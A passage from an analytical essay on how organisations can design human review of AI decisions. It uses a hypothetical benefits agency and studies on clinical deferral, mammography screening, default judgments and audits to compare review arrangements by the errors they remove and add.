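5. Decide who has the authority to accept those errors.
6. Record the choice, the reasons for it, and the results that would reopen it.

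### One agency and 100,000 claims

Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year with an AI system that is right 96% of the time. Without human review, it makes 4,000 errors. The agency is considering three other arrangements. (All the figures are invented, and a real agency would have to measure its own.)

Staff could review every claim. If they correct 30% of the AI's 4,000 wrong decisions and wrongly change 3% of its 96,000 right ones, they remove 1,200 errors and add 2,880.

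Staff could instead review only the 10,000 claims that the system flags as uncertain. Suppose the system is right on 75% of these, so they contain 2,500 errors. Staff have more time for each claim and more reason to doubt the system, so they correct half of the errors (1,250), but they also overturn 10% of the right decisions, which adds 750 errors.

Or the agency could let the system decide everything and hear appeals. Suppose 25% of the people who got a wrong decision appeal, along with 1% of everyone else. Suppose also that, of the appealed decisions, the agency corrects 60% of the wrong ones and reverses 10% of the right ones. Appeals then remove 600 errors and add 96.

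| Arrangement | Claims or appeals that staff examine | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Review of every claim | 100,000 | 1,200 | 2,880 | 5,680 |
| Review of flagged claims | 10,000 | 1,250 | 750 | 3,500 |
| Appeals only | 1,960 | 600 | 96 | 3,496 |
| Flagged review, then appeals | 11,840 | 1,775 | 847 | 3,072 |

The last row assumes that people appeal at the same rates, and with the same success, after a human review as after an automated decision.

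The review condition explains these results. Review helps only if c/w exceeds the number of right answers per wrong answer *among the cases that reviewers see*. Across all claims that number is 24, and the reviewers' c/w is only 10. Among flagged claims the number is 3, and their c/w is 5. Among appeals it is just under 1, because people who got a wrong decision are much more likely to appeal, and the staff's c/w is 6. So the agency can make review worthwhile by choosing the cases better, even if its reviewers get no better at telling right decisions from wrong ones.

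### Assumptions that change the ranking

The four-error gap between flagged review and appeals is too small to guide the choice, since a tiny change in any input would reverse it. The choice depends more on k, the harm of a typical wrongful override divided by the harm that a typical correction prevents. Counting the harm prevented by one correction as 1, flagged review prevents 1,250 − 750k of harm and appeals prevent 600 − 96k, which are equal when k is about 1. If most corrections restore money to people who need it, and most wrongful overrides pay people who don't qualify, k is probably below 1 and flagged review is better. Reviewing every claim is worse than reviewing flagged claims at any value of k, because it removes fewer errors and adds more.

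Other assumptions can also change the order:

| Changed assumption | Errors left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of every claim spoil 0.5% of right decisions instead of 3% | 3,280 | Full review becomes the best single arrangement |
| The system is right on 85% of flagged claims instead of 75% | 4,100 | Flagged review becomes worse than no review |
| Only 10% of people with a wrong decision appeal | 3,856 | Appeals fall well behind flagged review |
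| Half of the errors favour the claimant, who never appeals | 3,796 | Appeals fall behind flagged review |

The agency couldn't get the result in the first row just by telling reviewers to be more cautious. Under the signal detection model used earlier, reviewers with the same skill who spoiled only 0.5% of right decisions would correct only about 11% of wrong ones, leaving about as many errors as no review at all. To get down to 3,280 errors, the agency would need reviewers who are better at telling right decisions from wrong ones.

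The second row depends on how well the system flags the claims it is likely to get wrong. With these reviewers, reviewing flagged claims stops helping once the system is right on more than 83% of them. A vendor's update could raise accuracy on flagged claims above that level while also improving the system's overall accuracy.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Deferral depends on flagging the right cases for human review. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable setups. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. But a rule that sent any answer with a score below 0.99 to a person flagged 0.9% of answers under one setup and 41.0% under another. Part of that difference probably comes from how the experiment extracted the scores. Still, at those rates the benefits agency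 could have 900 reviews or 41,000, depending on a technical choice its managers might never hear about.

If an organisation runs the system several ways and sends people only the cases where the answers differ, reviewers will not see the errors that every setup shares. All eight setups gave the same wrong topic for 191 questions, according to the human coding used as the reference standard. Reviewers would therefore have missed more than half of the main setup's errors.

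Reviewers may also behave differently when they know the system has declined to answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and written cases of patients struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced the AI's wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you".

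The results below cover only the predictions the researchers marked for withholding. A missed treatment means the patient had the condition and the clinician didn't treat it.

| | Right treatment decisions | Missed treatments | Needless treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Clinician shown the AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Clinician told that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

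Deferral eliminated the increase in needless treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm they understood that deferral meant the AI was giving no opinion. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the conditions that the AI did mention. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but that comparison was exploratory.

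The experiment gave deferral an unrealistic advantage because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, whereas a real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. But the clinicians still saw the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions. A clinic could avoid this by withholding those too. An earlier study of wildlife images, which hid either everything or nothing, found that deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. Either way, the agency in the example has to measure how often its staff correct flagged claims when the system passes those claims to them, rather than infer the rate from how well they do without AI.

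A flag can also show the reviewer where to look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated checks on US food benefits before the state pays them. One approach ranked cases by risk of error and had staff search the riskiest. Another used an AI system to point out specific discrepancies, such as wages that didn't match a pay slip, starting with the riskiest cases. Under the main assumptions, the first approach cost about seven times as much as the second. But the simulation assumed that 80% of the AI's flags would be right, and that staff would fix 80% of the real errors it flagged but only half the errors when they had to search. It also appears to leave out wrongful overrides, which matter a great deal in the agency example. The results make a good case for a trial, but they don't show that an agency would save money in practice.

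People can also review only part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) divides the review of research papers into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. Under its rule, people judge an aspect if it matters to the outcome and the AI's score is a poor guide to what a human would think of it. If an AI always scores clarity too high, its scores can still be useful because a formula can subtract the excess. But people need to judge originality if the AI gives every paper the same score for it. With human judgments on three aspects, the researchers predicted papers' review scores almost as well as with all ten. However, they extracted those judgments from existing reviews and predicted the reviewers' own scores, which may not be a good measure of a paper's quality.

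### Two people and an AI judging separately

Deferral works badly if the AI is confidently wrong. The *hybrid confirmation tree* doesn't use the AI's confidence. A person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, decides.

*Beyond AI advice* tested this procedure on ten existing datasets, including skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It takes more labour, because someone has to judge every case and 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, needed a tiebreaker. A hospital could use junior staff for the first judgment and reserve its scarce experts for the disagreements.

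For yes-or-no decisions, the tree overrides the AI only if both people reject its answer. If each person is right with probability p, and their errors are independent of each other's and the AI's, then c is p² and w is (1 − p)². The tree therefore beats the AI alone if

(p / (1 − p))² > a / (1 − a)

With an AI that is 96% accurate, people need to be right at least 83% of the time. If the agency's staff are right 85% of the time, the tree would leave about 3,270 errors, fewer than flagged review or appeals alone. But staff would have to make nearly 118,000 judgments.

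But the cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. Suppose the staff are still right 85% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time on claims that the AI gets wrong. The tree would then leave about 4,760 errors, which is worse than no review. The real datasets look closer to this example. By multiplying their averages, we can estimate that the tree corrected the AI in about 6% of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in another 6%, so it did about as well as the AI alone.

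The tree did worst on fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. When people can barely do the task, an organisation would do better to accept more of the AI's answers than to add a second person.

One advantage of the tree, which an error count doesn't measure, is that at least one person always reaches the final answer without seeing the AI's. That person can give their own reasons for the answer, which a reviewer who has only approved the AI's answer often can't do.

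### Reading mammograms by risk

Rajpurkar and Topol have urged radiologists to divide work with AI instead of merging their judgment with it, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*. Breast screening provides the best evidence on how to do this. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 99% of the women screened have no cancer.

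*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the images before turning on the AI's marks. For the riskiest 1%, they were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. This instruction should reduce mistaken overrides, because doubt alone isn't enough to reject the AI's warning.

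The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the false-alarm rate was almost the same.

Some cancers would never have harmed the woman, so finding more of them is not enough to show that screening has improved. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include many that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result ruled out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

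The trial is strong evidence that a screening programme can cut human reading by almost half without missing more cancers. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether the remaining human readings improved on the AI's decisions.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 260,739 women in Germany whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist using AI. The software tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal, but radiologists still read them. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, so 1,885 had a false alarm. Even before counting the radiologists' time, those recalls were worthwhile only if missing one cancer does more harm than about 94 false alarms. Some people would accept that trade, and a screening programme should ask the women it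 screens whether they would.

The software also checked the radiologists' decisions. If a radiologist called a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. The alerts that radiologists accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists' checks of the AI's "normal" tags led to a tenth as many diagnoses and more than three times as many recalls.

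There are reasons for caution about the figure of 20 cancers. In the comparison group, where radiologists didn't see the tags, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the AI considered normal, nearly twice the rate in the group where they could see them. The tag may have made radiologists less careful. But radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed, and with so few cancers, chance could explain much of the gap. Nobody knows how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

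Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than under standard reading (it was 17.6% higher in the study itself), and recalls would have been 15% lower.

In a Spanish trial of this kind of automation, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared standard double reading with a partly automated method on the same 31,301 women's images. The AI cleared low-risk images by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI cleared 19,917 images without a human reading. Radiologists had 63.6% less work and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the trial's limit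 allowed. The extra recalls must have come from images that radiologists read with AI support, since the AI recalled nobody by itself. A programme worried about needless recalls should therefore check how its radiologists use the AI's warnings before attributing the recalls to the automated clearances.

### Tools that help people check

An organisation may be able to make its reviewers more accurate instead of sending them fewer cases. The most promising tools let reviewers quickly check the AI's answer against the evidence.

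When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a US court can give the other side a *default judgment*. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each request from companies that buy old debts, and the files average 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 of these requests that the court had granted. In 4% of them, defects should have prevented any judgment, and in 10%, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount.

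They built a tool that checks each legal requirement, recommends an answer and links it to the exact passage in the file. They then gave 66 law students cases to review, half of them with the tool. Students with the tool were right on 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements and took about a quarter less time. The results for some of the seven requirements show how people, AI and the two together compared:

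| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The AI was more accurate than the students on all seven requirements, yet their review didn't lower its accuracy on six of them. The small gains over the AI alone weren't statistically significant, so the result is best read as no change in accuracy on those six. This is still much better than the results of most of the experiments described earlier. A student can confirm a payment date in seconds by reading the highlighted line. The tool is probably less help when the file lacks a document it should contain, because no highlighted passage can prove that the document is missing.

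The students had ten minutes per case, a checklist and 80 minutes of training, so a court would need to test the tool on attorneys who have four minutes per case and a long queue. It should also compare the results with those of its current review. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, though Worledge and colleagues found serious defects in six.

How well other tools work depends heavily on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people problems on which the AI was right 60% of the time. On logic questions from a law school entrance test, people who saw the AI's written explanations were right 72.5% of the time, which was better than the AI alone or people given any other kind of help. They corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors and rejected about 11% of its right answers. At those rates, review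 would help only if the AI were less than about 81% accurate, so it would not help the benefits agency's system. On visual puzzles, people did no better with explanations than with just the AI's answer. A rule that accepted the AI's answer when the AI was confident and otherwise kept the person's did better than any group of people, but the researchers tested it afterwards on answers they had already collected. Each group had only 20 people.

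Checking can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people knew that the AI was usually right. In the first, some participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They did better on questions that the AI got wrong, but not overall. In the second, participants researched the AI's answers online, and one group also got the AI's guidance on what to look for. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

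So an organisation should judge a tool by planting errors and measuring c and w with and without it, not by whether reviewers like it or feel more certain. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment and concluded that people had probably helped because they had knowledge the model lacked. That advantage will shrink as models improve. A reviewer who has met the claimant or can phone the employer may keep it longer than one who reads the same file as the AI.

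### Letting the machine approve but not refuse

An agency can also choose cases for review by the kind of decision. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for distributing humanitarian aid, with the rule that it may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The model has not yet been trained on real decisions, so the rule is a design principle with no results to support it. California's restrictions on health insurers apply a similar idea to denials of care.

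In the agency example, suppose the system refuses 20,000 of the 100,000 claims, and 2,000 of these refusals are wrong. The other 2,000 errors are approvals of claims it should have refused. If the reviewers who did so badly on the full caseload check only the refusals, with the same c of 0.30 and w of 0.03, they correct 600 wrong refusals and overturn 540 right ones. Total errors fall slightly, from 4,000 to 3,940. More importantly, 600 people get benefits they were wrongly refused, and the reviewers can't take benefits away from anyone.

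This arrangement doesn't catch the 2,000 wrong approvals, so the agency needs another way to find them. It also works less well when the budget is fixed. If there is food for 1,000 families and the model ranks a family 5,000th, that family gets no food even though the model never issued a refusal. An aid organisation with that problem should have people set the ranking rule and check both the names that come up for approval and samples from the bottom of the queue.

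### Appeals and random audits

Appeals take few reviews for each error they correct, because the people affected choose the cases and often know facts that the system lacks. In the example, appeals correct 600 errors with fewer than 2,000 reviews. But those 600 people have already received a wrong decision, and some will have missed the rent before it is corrected. An agency can keep paying existing claimants until it has decided their appeals, though this won't help first-time applicants.

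Appeals are a poor guide to the system's accuracy. In the example, 696 of the 1,960 appeals succeed, or about 36%, while the system is wrong in 4% of cases. A newspaper that reported the 36% reversal rate might convince readers that the system is wrong far more often than it is. A low number of appeals can also mislead, because the agency may have made it hard to appeal.

A random audit can give an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If auditors examine 2,000 of the agency's claims (2%) and the true error rate is 4%, their estimate should fall within about 0.9 percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time. The audit requires a reference standard more accurate than the ordinary decision. Chohlas-Wood describes an example from the US food benefit programme, in which each state draws a random sample of households every month, and auditors recheck the files, interview people again and collect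 new information. The audits count underpayments as well as overpayments. From October 2027, states with high error rates will have to pay part of the benefits themselves, so they have a strong reason to care about the result.

An audit of 2,000 claims would detect a rise in the error rate from 4% to 6%, but it couldn't reliably distinguish 3.5% from 4%. To find out whether flagged review helps, the agency would do better to audit the overrides. In the example, flagged review produces 2,000 overrides, and 62.5% of them are corrections. Auditing a random 200 would give an estimated range for that share of about 56% to 69%, which is enough to show that corrections outnumber new errors.

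Small groups need their own samples. If 2% of claimants belong to a group that the system may serve badly, a 2% audit would include only about 40 of them. If the system were wrong for 10% of that group, the audit's estimate of that error rate could be off by 9 percentage points. The agency should audit a larger share of that group's claims and give each one less weight when estimating the overall error rate.

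### Requirements that have no price in errors

Many people will object that accountability and legitimacy can't be measured in errors. A defendant's right to a hearing isn't equivalent to some number of wrong bail decisions, and a table that treats it that way misrepresents what a right is.

An organisation can treat these things as fixed requirements instead of assigning each a value. It can then rule out every arrangement that fails a requirement and choose the least harmful of the rest. The benefits agency might require that a named official answer for the system, that every refusal come with the main reasons, and that anyone refused can speak within ten days to someone with the power to change the decision. Review of flagged claims followed by appeals can meet all three requirements, whereas having staff sign off every claim after a few seconds might meet none.

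The comparison still matters to an agency that believes a person must judge every claim, because the agency can reduce errors without giving up accountability. Ordinary review nominally meets this requirement and leaves 5,680 errors. The confirmation tree meets it better, since someone reaches each answer independently, and leaves about 3,270 errors if the independence assumption holds, or about 4,760 in the less favourable case.

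The objection identifies a real danger. People tend to pay more attention to things that have numbers attached, and a manager who sees the error counts first may decide that a hearing was never that important. The procedure therefore starts with the requirements. But "legitimacy" is vague enough to justify whatever an organisation already does, so each requirement should be specific enough that an outsider could tell if the agency had broken it, as with a ten-day limit. The agency should also publish how many extra errors each requirement causes. People can reasonably insist on a right that causes 500 extra errors a year, but those who would suffer the errors should know the figure.

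### Who decides, and what would reopen the decision

Yorke analysed 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they call for testing and oversight but let public bodies and suppliers make important choices about measures, thresholds and how to carry out the checks. This is sensible up to a point, since a regulator can't know the right threshold for every task, but it also means that a supplier's default setting can determine how many people get a human review.

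The people who run the system shouldn't be the only ones who decide which errors are acceptable. A vendor gains from less review, and the reviewers' profession may gain from more. A patient can choose for herself, but for decisions about benefits or bail, a public body that answers to the people affected should decide how harmful each kind of error is compared with the others and which requirements are fixed. Technical staff can then work out which review arrangement does best by those standards.

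The record of the decision can be short. The agency might write that it chose flagged review followed by appeals because the combination left the fewest errors in its test and met its three requirements. It would then list the results that reopen the choice:

- An audit puts the system's own error rate above 5%.
- Fewer than half of the audited overrides are corrections.
- The system is right on more than 83% of flagged claims.
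- One group's error rate is more than twice the average.
- The vendor replaces the model, or the law changes what a claim must show.

Some of these would lead to more human review and others to less. For example, if the system becomes right on more than 83% of the claims it flags, the reviewers will start to add more errors than they remove unless they improve too. The agency should then narrow the criteria for flagging claims or drop that review. Utah's prescribing pilots were designed from the start to reduce physicians' checks in stages. An agency can plan to increase or reduce review in the same way, as long as someone has a deadline for looking at the results and the authority to act on them.
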